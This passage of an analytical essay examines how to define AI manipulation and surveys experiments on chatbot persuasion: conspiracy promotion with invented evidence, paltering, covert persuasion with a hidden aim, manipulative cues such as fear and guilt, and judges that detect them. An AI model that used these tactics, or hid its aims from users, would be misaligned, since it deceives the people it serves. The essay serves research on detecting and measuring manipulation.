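It was harder to identify the purpose of the concealment. Telling the models to maximise returns made them conceal more when concealment preserved the profits, but also slightly more when it forfeited them, which makes no sense for a system pursuing profit. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did not reliably register the payoffs.

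Even when an AI's aim is clear, it may have come from the prompt or the training data rather than the model. The source matters to whoever has to fix the system, but a patient who took a useless drug on its advice is no better off if the aim came from the hospital. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could attribute an intention to an AI based on what its designers or users intended, the purpose of the product, or its foreseeable effects. Foreseeable effects would be the easiest to prove, but courts that relied on them would be testing outcomes instead of aims.

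### Byrnes's review of possible definitions

These methods mostly concern beliefs. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) worries more about desires. Many plans for safe AI involve helping people get what they want, but people are often unsure what they want, and an AI could change their desires. Byrnes looks for a definition of manipulation precise enough to build into a very capable AI's goals, and doubts that one exists.

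One problem, Byrnes argues, is that the everyday idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we attribute the press to Bob's will instead of Ahmed's, as if a will had no causes of its own. An AI that could predict people very well would see causes behind all their choices, including the ones we call free, and might find no use for the distinction.

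One commenter replied that deception doesn't require such a picture, because it is enough that Bob gave Ahmed a false belief and Ahmed's action then served Bob. Ward and colleagues' definition supports this reply, since it refers only to what agents would do under different conditions. But the definition doesn't cover an AI that changes what Ahmed wants without giving him false beliefs, which is the case Byrnes cares about most.

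Max Harms proposed penalising an AI for any difference between a person's values and what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing. Harms admitted that this would discourage even a harmless talk about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts also change what people want. Harms answered that the penalty applies only to basic values, not to plans, so the AI may tell someone that the shop is closed but should not tell harrowing stories about pigs that make the person care more about pigs. Byrnes conceded that the objection might be overstated, but did not know how to train an AI to respect a distinction as abstract as the one between basic values and plans.

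The distinction also misses a lot of ordinary manipulation. The promoting adviser misinforms its patients, which changes their plans but not their basic values, since they want to get well both before and after they talk to it. Harms's rule would need a separate rule about beliefs to cover such cases.

**Comparison with idealised reflection.** An AI could count as manipulating someone if it pushes them away from what they would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thought, and as counselling them if it pushes them towards that conclusion. Byrnes thinks this test is worth considering, but asks whether such reflection has a definite result, whether a person might go mad in the process, and how anyone could train an AI to aim at something so abstract. The test also depends only on the direction of the push, so a campaigner who terrified a smoker into quitting would not count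 as manipulating him if calm thought would have led him to quit.

**Indifference to the conclusion.** The AI could supply relevant information without optimising for what the person ends up wanting. This nearly reverses Klenk's carelessness, since the speaker cares about giving reasons and not about the result. Byrnes says this proposal fits our intuitions well but rejects it, because a good explainer has to care whether the listener understands. Byrnes expects the most important use of advanced AI to be discovering difficult truths and explaining them to us. An AI that did that well would notice where we were confused and keep looking for a clearer explanation, so it would be optimising for a change in our minds.

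Changing a person's goals tends to have large effects later, so a general penalty on large effects might discourage it. Byrnes answers that good advice changes goals too. The penalty could even be higher for honest advice than for manipulation. Telling a woman that the lump in her breast needs a biopsy may change the rest of her life, while tricking her into buying a more expensive shampoo changes very little.

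An AI could learn which interactions people regard as good or bad and avoid the bad ones. People tend to call influence they welcome "counsel" and influence they resent "manipulation", so this would capture much of how they use the words. The AI would have to rely on judgments people made before the interaction, because a brainwashed person may be delighted with the result. Byrnes objects that an AI with goals of its own could gradually shift human judgment over years, until people approved of what it wanted to do.

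One of the more hopeful commenters suggested telling the AI to report anything its user might consider manipulative, so that the user could settle doubtful cases. Another commenter replied that a clever AI with preferences of its own could keep the user from ever asking the question that would expose it. Byrnes makes no claim about how well learned judgment would work for language models, though it is the proposal closest to how companies train them now.

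### Aiming at understanding without aiming at a conclusion

Byrnes's objection to indifference is strong against an AI that doesn't care about anything the listener believes. Another commenter proposed a narrower indifference, in which the AI tries to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments but does not try to affect their verdict. If someone understood a warning perfectly and dismissed it out of prejudice, this AI would not try to change their mind.

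Teachers and doctors quite often explain a choice without steering it. Suppose 100 patients have identical scans and must choose between surgery and antibiotics. Half dread an operation, and half dread a second attack. An adviser can check whether each patient knows the odds, and try a different explanation if not, without checking what the patient chose. Once they know the odds, the patients who dread surgery will mostly choose antibiotics, and those who dread a second attack will mostly choose surgery. If the adviser instead wants them all to choose surgery, it will find the argument that works on each patient, and nearly all 100 will have the operation.

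One test from the same discussion is whether the outcome depends on who is listening. A counsellor's listeners reach different conclusions because they are different people. A manipulator may study listeners just as closely, but does so to lead them all to the same conclusion.

The test fails for arithmetic, since a good teacher leads every pupil to conclude that a half plus a third is five-sixths. The teaching is still honest because the teacher would have taught a different answer if the sum had been different. A better test would change the facts, the listener's values and the speaker's interests one at a time. After an honest explanation, the listener's conclusion should change with the facts and the values but not with the speaker's interests. The promoting adviser fails this test because its patients' choices change when the commission moves to another drug but not when the promoted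 drug stops working.

Byrnes anticipates part of this and replies that beliefs and desires are entangled. An AI that teaches people how farmed pigs live can predict that many of them will eat less pork. If it chose the subject because people had asked about it, the change in diet is a side effect. But it might have chosen the subject to change their diet, and still explained it accurately. That aim would lie in the choice of subject, and a quiz on pig farming would not detect it.

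One remedy, close to another commenter's suggestion, is for the AI to answer the questions people ask without considering what their new beliefs will lead them to do. This would keep it from choosing subjects for their effects, but would also make it less useful to a patient who has never heard of the complication he ought to be asking about. Helping someone understand is a different aim from leading him to a particular conclusion, but an AI that volunteers information needs some rule for deciding what is worth volunteering, and the second aim can influence that rule.

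### Whether manipulation has a natural definition

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied to Byrnes that a natural definition of manipulation probably exists. Wentworth assumes that a general intelligence solves problems by breaking them into subproblems and passing these to further instances of itself. An instance working on one subgoal could often do better by overwriting another instance's subgoal to recruit its help. A mind whose parts did this constantly could not finish anything complicated. Any working general intelligence must therefore have some method of stopping its parts from manipulating each other, and Wentworth guesses that different minds would arrive at much the same method. He admits that the argument doesn't show what that method is.

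Byrnes answered with the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet sweater. The dryer's hottest setting would work but would shrink the sweater, and the person does not give up on looking nice just to get it dry. In Byrnes's view, this is because the mind has no separate drying module that could work against the larger goal. It attends to one part of a plan at a time, as an eye moves over a large painting, while the rest stays active in the background. The obvious lesson for AI would be that it should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop ideas that conflict with them.

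Wentworth thought the danger was that a drying module would take over the attention the other goal needs, rather than delete that goal. People do become so absorbed in a subgoal that they forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed that this happens, but said that people later notice the failure and learn from it.

Wentworth's argument gives some reason to keep looking, but it concerns the parts of one mind, while manipulation involves two separate minds. A person's plans to dry a sweater and to look nice serve the same preferences, so she is worse off when one interferes with the other, and she learns to avoid this. An AI that manipulates its user may lose nothing. The rule that keeps a mind's parts from interfering with each other may depend on their shared interest.

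Another commenter made the natural definition more specific. Reasoners that discover a trick for overwriting goals would protect themselves against it, so over time only some kinds of influence would still work on them. They would probably remain open to evidence, explanations and disagreement, because blocking these would make them reason worse. On this view, manipulation is influence that a person would block if they understood how it worked. This definition would cover the promoting adviser, and probably guilt trips too, though people differ in what they would want to block.

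### An honest adviser with a bias

If the speaker's aim is what matters, the simplest test is to ask about it. In the comments on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined asking an AI, "What are you trying to achieve in this conversation?" If it answers that it wants to make him believe something, he can tell it to stop. If it lies, it will have to keep its other answers consistent with the lie, and further questions may expose it. Christiano hopes this will replace a blurry distinction with a sharp one, between an AI that is helping and one that is constructing an elaborate web of lies.

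Armstrong replied that it is trivial to mislead people with truthful answers. An AI helping a rich old man with his will could say that it is trying to help him write it as well as he can, and this might be true even while it steered him towards one nephew. A model's explanation of its reasons can also be made up. When Shkolnikov randomly determined which of ten options a model picked, the model's later explanations fitted whichever option came up.

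Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, described a case that Christiano's test would miss even if the AI answered every question honestly and correctly. The AI tells its user that, as far as it understands moral philosophy, he should probably hold some value he doesn't currently hold. It offers to set out the main arguments for and against, and he agrees. But its understanding is biased, so it gives some kinds of argument too much weight and others too little. It works hard to make the arguments easy to follow, which also makes them very convincing. He asks many questions, gets honest answers, finds nothing wrong and adopts a mistaken value.

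The AI has hidden nothing and aims only to help the user think. It isn't deceiving him under Ward and colleagues' definition either, because it acts as though its claims are true. If manipulation requires a bad aim, this is only an honest mistake, but he still ends up as wrong as a manipulator could have made him.

Christiano accepted that this could happen but treated it as a separate problem. His goal is an AI that helps people deliberate in the way they want, and people also make moral errors on their own. Wei Dai worried that small errors could accumulate, because the AI takes its guidance from the user's current values, and once it has shifted them, nothing pulls them back.

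The auditor's method from the drug example would help little here. She caught the promoting adviser because she knew which patients the drug had failed, but nobody has an agreed list of correct moral conclusions. She could test the AI on questions that almost everyone answers the same way, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun, but its bias might appear only on open questions. Wei Dai asked for an AI at least as competent at philosophy as it is at persuasion.

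## What makes AI persuasion work

The man in Wei Dai's example thought hard about his AI's arguments, asked many questions and still adopted a mistaken value. Psychologists have studied for decades how a listener's thinking affects persuasion. More recently, researchers have had chatbots argue with tens of thousands of people and measured what changed their minds.

### Two routes to persuasion, or one

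In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that persuasion can take two routes. On the *central* route, people think about the arguments and accept the ones they find good. On the *peripheral* route, they change their minds with little thought, in response to a cue such as the speaker's title or good looks, or the number of arguments. The routes are the two ends of a continuum of *elaboration*, which is how much a listener thinks about the message's content. People elaborate more when the issue matters to them and when they have the time and knowledge to follow the arguments.

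In an experiment they ran with Rachel Goldman, students heard a proposal for a compulsory final exam that would start either the next year, in time to affect them, or ten years later. Students who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to whether the proposal seemed to come from an expert commission or a high-school class.

Petty and Cacioppo's continuum measures how much the listener thinks, which is separate from whether the speaker is trying to inform her. The central route therefore can't be equated with explanation, or the peripheral route with manipulation. A patient who takes a pill because his pharmacist recommends it is following a cue, but nobody has manipulated him. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge thinks as carefully as anyone could and still convicts 30 innocent people. Petty and Cacioppo also counted an argument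 as strong if it produced mostly favourable thoughts in pilot tests, and a well-made falsehood can do that.

Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson argued in 1999 that there is only one route to persuasion, because listeners treat both cues and arguments as evidence and reason from them in the same way. "Experts are usually right, and she is an expert" has the same form as "exams that raise salaries are worthwhile, and this one would." They suspected that earlier experiments had found two routes because the cues were short and easy while the arguments were long and hard. When they made the description of the speaker's expertise long and hard too, it had more effect on listeners who cared about the issue. Defenders of the two-route model replied that it had always allowed the same information to serve as a cue for one person and an argument for another, so the two theories may be more similar than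 they seem.

If Kruglanski and Thompson are right, no kind of content, whether a statistic, a story or an endorsement, is manipulative in itself. One has to ask whether the evidence is true and whether the listener's rule for using it is good. An actor in a white coat gives listeners a false premise, that he is a doctor, and exploits their fairly good rule that doctors know about medicine. The rule that someone with many arguments probably has a strong case is also fairly good when the speaker has to find each argument, but much worse when the speaker can produce 30 in a few seconds, as a chatbot can.

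### The effect of supplying more facts

Chatbots are convenient for testing such theories because they can follow a different instruction in every conversation. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI persuades better by tailoring a message to its reader or by using interaction to make people elaborate. Neither approach was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

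Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger test in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The study covered 707 issues and 19 models, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Interaction did help in this study, where a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model.

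The researchers also gave the models one of eight strategies at random. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Two well-known psychological techniques did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive: moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on asking about people's experiences and listening.

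Personalisation mattered little, as giving the models information about each participant, such as age, politics and reasons for their view, added only 0.43 points on average. Yet most scholars agree that messages aimed at particular people or groups are persuasive, according to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*.

Across the experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the instructions but not the number of claims, so part of the association may be due to something else about fact-filled replies, such as a confident tone.

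Training a model to persuade had a larger effect than personalisation. Researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models. It raised one small model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

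Accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but only 62% of those made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o when it was told to supply facts, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instruction, training and personalisation would move opinion by 15.9 points, against an average of 9.4. That combination would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average condition made fewer than six, 16% of them inaccurate. It would therefore make about seven times as many false claims as the average condition and more than three times as many true ones.

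False claims may be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason the claims persuade. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, a co-author of the study, told Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. When the team told one model to make up its information, it became no more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, among conditions with the same number of claims, those with more false claims weren't more persuasive.

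*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Hause Lin and colleagues in which facts also helped persuade voters. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2–3 points on a 100-point scale. Of the 27 rhetorical strategies the researchers checked, supplying facts was one of the best predictors of success, ahead of emotional appeals and calls to vote. The chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, but those supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims.

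The most persuasive chatbots in these experiments therefore behaved much like good explainers, answering people's points with evidence. But researchers can't tell from a change in opinion whether the evidence was representative, and a fact-checker who examines claims one at a time won't notice relevant facts that a chatbot left out.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 conspiracy believers discuss a theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded with evidence tailored to them. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20%. Many psychologists had expected facts to be useless against conspiracy theories, because believers seemed to need their beliefs.

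*Just the facts* varied the conversations in eight ways, with 1,297 participants, to find out what made them persuasive. The chatbot still reduced conspiracy beliefs when it told people that it wanted to change their minds, and when it kept its answers short. It failed only when it had to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. Whether people think they are talking to an AI seems to matter less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that the conversations also reduced belief when participants thought they were talking to a human.

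In one version in *Just the facts*, the chatbot offered factual information without otherwise trying to persuade, and it too reduced belief. A chatbot instructed to inform and one instructed to persuade can evidently have similar effects, at least when the facts favour the persuader's side.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people of claims that the facts contradict. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for it or against it. A fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for the theory with invented evidence, that estimate rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after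 a second conversation in which the chatbot corrected its false claims.

The table gives the average change in belief on a 100-point scale.

| Chatbot | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
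| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

For both versions of GPT-4o that were free to lie, the difference between arguing for the theories and arguing against them was not statistically significant. People rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and said they had learned more from them. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote the theories. It usually argued against them instead, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

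Telling GPT-4o to use only true claims made it roughly two-thirds less effective at promoting the theories, but had little effect on how well it debunked them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model declined to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for a theory, it made very few false claims and still had 64% of its former effect. Costello and colleagues think it did this by paltering, which means stressing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Claude was the most effective promoter even though it made about half as many false claims as Gemini or Grok, but the models differ in too many ways to say why.

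There were some signs that truth had an advantage. With the unrestricted GPT-4o, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. In the last of the four experiments, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after talking to the chatbot. Debunking the theory made them much less willing to share posts that supported it, while promoting it changed their posts much less. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe.

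### Looking for an advantage for truth

There are good theoretical arguments for and against the idea that truth has an advantage in persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that true explanations are consistent with one another and with what people observe, while someone defending a falsehood eventually has to hide a contradiction. But a liar can choose whatever claims sound best, whereas an honest speaker is limited to the facts.

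The cleanest test would pair sound arguments with equally persuasive misleading ones, then check whether anything helps listeners tell them apart. Costello and colleagues come close, since their chatbots were about equally persuasive in both directions. But they matched whole conversations rather than individual arguments, and the two sides defended opposite conclusions.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used questions with definite answers, such as trivia. Participants took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for correct answers. On each question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them to either the right answer or the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, compared with 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and 55.1% when it argued for the wrong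 one.

Deceptive persuasion lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, while truthful persuasion raised it by 12.2. But people had more correct answers to lose than errors to correct. Truthful persuasion removed about 41% of the errors they would otherwise have made (12.2 out of 29.8), while deceptive persuasion removed about 22% of their correct answers (15.1 out of 70.2). By this measure, truthful persuasion was clearly more effective, probably because people already knew something about many of the questions.

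They also learned from experience. Their compliance with Claude's wrong advice fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their compliance with its right advice did not fall significantly. When someone stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, their compliance on later questions dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. A listener who can recognise some of a speaker's errors can discount the rest of what the speaker says. This protection is weaker for a patient who knows nothing about his illness or an engineer who can't follow the code her AI writes.

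An older experiment seems to show that deception is more persuasive than honesty. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, showed people news headlines with explanations by GPT-3 of why each was true or false. Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones, by 0.29 to 0.40 points on a five-point scale. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it has the same problem of limited room for ratings to change. Someone who already doubts a false headline can't lower her rating much when an honest explanation agrees with her.

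They also found, more encouragingly, that deceptive explanations of false headlines were less convincing when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons. Readers could apparently notice a gap in the logic without knowing the facts, but this does not help them against a valid argument from a false premise.

### Outpacing the experts

If chatbots persuade by supplying facts, they should be hardest to beat where facts matter most. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders across 18,978 conversations in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. AI moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 4.7 for ordinary online workers.

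The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they improved only slightly. The gap closed when the AI was held to the debaters' message length and pace, about 55 words per message and a minute and a half over each. Under those limits, it did no better than the debaters, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

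The study doesn't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. In Petty and Cacioppo's terms, both would be central-route persuasion. The number of claims might also work as a peripheral cue that the case is strong. Peripheral persuasion usually fades faster, but AI's effects faded no faster than those of the debaters and other humans. Five to ten months later, 1.9 of AI's original 12.9 points remained, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

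Studies that followed up sooner found that more of the persuasive effect remained. About 40% of GPT-4o's effect on policy opinions and a third of the effect on voters remained after one month, and the drop in conspiracy beliefs persisted after two months.

Listeners were poor judges of accuracy. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked them afterwards whether their partner had lied or made things up, their answers had almost no relation to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims, like accurate ones, were associated with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. Asking people whether they found an explanation informative is therefore a poor way to tell whether it was honest. Nobody could look up 37 claims during a 14-minute chat, so people probably hadn't checked most of the claims that changed their minds.

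The advantage extended to charitable donations. In a final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by 21.3p, compared with 6.6p for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. The AI was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

### When the chatbot hides its aim

In nearly all these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with a chatbot that was openly arguing a case. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a situation closer to ordinary use. They built a general-purpose assistant that 3,160 American voters used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to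 everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used a normal version and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the participants had voted on a monthly payment of $1,500, the covert persuasion would have shifted the result by an estimated 1 percentage point, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by 21 points. The 21 points measure a change in how many people support the policy, so they aren't comparable with the shifts in average agreement in the other studies. On the study's five-point scale, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points, about 12% of the range, close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found.

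The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade people, since it raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of its users never saw it raised. When it did argue, it used a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open chatbot's effect immediately after the conversation, while some covert arguments were weeks old by then. Timing explains only part of the difference in effect, however. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot an opening to raise the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was still under a third of the open one.

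An earlier part of the study suggests that hiding the aim did not make the covert version weak. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which they instructed either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations more than the balanced one, and a difference of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later. This difference also measures fairly directly how much one-sided emphasis can shift opinion when people are already discussing the subject.

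Users of the covert version were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Users of the open version noticed the attempt far more, yet it still changed their minds. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which makes the covert chatbot the clearer case, although the open one changed more minds.

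## Measuring manipulation separately from persuasive success

A chatbot can change people's minds without manipulating them, and it can try to manipulate them and fail. Measuring only changes of mind doesn't show whether the chatbot used manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore measured both the *propensity* of Gemini 3 Pro (how often it used recognisable manipulative tactics) and its *efficacy* (how much it changed what people believed and did).

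### Three ways of making a one-sided case

The nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India, with 10,101 participants in all. In the policy experiments, people considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two supplements, one of which worked better but carried more risk of side effects.

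Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third, chosen at random, then talked to a *cue-instructed* AI, which had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions to pursue it with particular manipulative tactics, or cues. Another third talked to a *goal-only* AI, which also had a covert goal but was not instructed to use the cues and was told not to invent information or deceive anyone. The rest talked to no AI and turned over cards with short arguments or reviews.

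The cards were also one-sided, so comparing them with the AI shows what a conversation adds to a biased selection of arguments. It doesn't show how much harm the bias does. The goal-only AI closely resembles the recruiting adviser, which picks true sentences to get patients to agree to surgery.

Participants then gave their view again. The researchers counted a view as *strengthened* if someone who began neutral or on the favoured side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. They counted it as *switched* if someone who began on the other side crossed the midpoint.

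Each experiment also measured two actions. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and stake an extra $1 on the mix of funds they had chosen. In health, they could ask to see an adviser and trade some of their bonus for a few days' supply of a supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.

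### The eight cues

The researchers chose eight cues from a longer list after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The right-hand column below gives invented examples of honest remarks that a judge could mistake for each cue.

| Cue | What counts | An honest remark that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a real danger or making one up | "Untreated sepsis can kill within hours." |
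| Appeal to guilt | Making people feel that they have done harm, or will do harm by not acting | "Your smoking is making your son's asthma worse." |
| Othering and maligning | Giving an out-group bad traits or blaming it unfairly | "Tobacco companies hid what they knew about cancer." |
| Doubt in one's environment | Questioning information from other people, institutions or the media | "That email isn't from your bank." |
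| Doubt in one's perception | Questioning someone's views, abilities or memory | "I think you've misread the dose on the label." |
| False promises | Offering a reward that is very unlikely to arrive | "You will probably feel better within a week." |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of a person or group | "Most people your age have had this vaccine." |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision by stressing limited time or supply | "Applications close at midnight." |

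A second AI, the judge, read the replies and marked the cues. It was right on 94.8% of clear examples labelled by experts. A harder set came mostly from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On this set, the judge matched human raters only 57.3% of the time, and the humans confirmed about 70% of the cues it reported. The hard set contained no obvious negatives, so 57.3% is not the judge's accuracy in ordinary use. In simulated conversations where the model only had to help a user decide, the judge found cues in 1.9% of replies, which suggests that it rarely mistakes plain help for manipulation.

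### More cues, but not clearly more success

In the policy experiments, cues appeared in 30.3% of the cue-instructed AI's replies and 8.8% of the goal-only AI's. Appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt were the most common. The researchers did not count cues in finance or health, because they had validated the judge only on policy conversations.

These are rates per reply, and each conversation had at least five exchanges. If cues occurred independently across replies, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one cue at a rate of 8.8% (1 − 0.912⁵), and 84% would at a rate of 30.3%. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real shares are likely to be lower.

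The table shows the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal-only AI | Cue-instructed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: view switched | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: signed petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Policy: gave money | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: view switched | 35 | 62 | 65 |
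| Finance: asked for adviser | 17 | 19 | 20 |
| Finance: staked money | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: preference strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
| Health: preference switched | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20 | 21 | 21 |
| Health: paid for trial | 10 | 10 | 11 |

In policy, the cue-instructed AI used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the goal-only AI, yet the two did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. Across policy, finance and health, they differed significantly on only three of the twelve outcomes. The cue-instructed AI strengthened more views in finance, and it strengthened and switched more preferences in health. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues does not consistently predict persuasive success, so evaluators need to measure both the cues and the success.

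The conclusion is sound, but it doesn't show that the cues have no effect. In policy, the cue-instructed AI switched about 3 percentage points more of its opponents. Given the size of the groups, the true difference could range from about 3 points in the other direction to almost 10 points in its favour. The cue-instructed AI also did better on all six belief outcomes, each measured in a separate group of people. If the instructions made no difference, that would happen one time in 64.

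The three clear exceptions are also hard to interpret, because they occurred in the two subjects where nobody counted cues. Even if the cue-instructed AI used more cues there, some of the gap between the two AIs could come from false claims rather than from fear or guilt, because the goal-only AI was instructed not to deceive anyone.

Measured efficacy also depends heavily on what the AI is compared with. In finance, the odds that someone's view strengthened were 4.76 times as high with the cue-instructed AI as with cards, but only 1.46 times as high in policy and 1.04 times in health. The finance ratio is high because the finance cards strengthened few views, so it doesn't show that people are most vulnerable to the AI in finance. The AI strengthened a smaller share of views there (49%) than in policy (56%) or health (59%).

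In health, the cards took the form of reviews from a focus group, and they strengthened more preferences than the goal-only AI did. Participants rated the AI's knowledge of health at 2.78 out of 5, compared with 4.32 for policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on health topics may have made the model duller by making it stick closely to its instructions.

Results from India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves and their money in policy and health, though fewer strengthened their views. These comparisons pool the AI conversations with the cards, so they may reflect how people in each country respond to petitions, offers and online studies in general. They are still a good reason not to assume that a result from one country holds in another.

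### Which cues went with changed minds

The researchers also checked whether people changed their minds more in conversations that contained a particular cue. Othering and casting doubt on someone's environment were associated with more belief change, while appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour.

The researchers did not assign individual cues at random, so their results don't show that guilt backfires. If the AI appealed to guilt only after someone had rejected two of its arguments, for example, guilt would appear mostly in conversations with stubborn people. It would then be associated with less belief change even if it persuaded a few of them.

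The topic could also bias the results in the opposite direction. One of the American questions was whether the government should stop funding the public broadcasters NPR and PBS. Arguing for that is difficult without questioning the media, which counts as the cue of casting doubt on someone's environment. If the case for cutting the funding happened to be persuasive, the cue would seem to be the cause even if it had no effect.

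The correlations are also exploratory. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests, and they revised the correlations after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, of which one or two would look significant by chance. A better test would be to tell the AI to use guilt in some conversations, chosen at random, and not in others.

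### Reading the plan as well as the reply

A judge that sees only an AI's replies has to guess why the AI wrote them. In *CogManip*, Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026) also gave their judge the AI's private reasoning. They tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios in which an assistant helps someone with a problem such as a purchase, a career decision or loneliness. Every assistant had a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. At each of four turns, it wrote down its strategy, hidden from the user, before replying. GPT-4o played the user and also judged the conversations, scoring each from 0 to 10 on 15 strategies.

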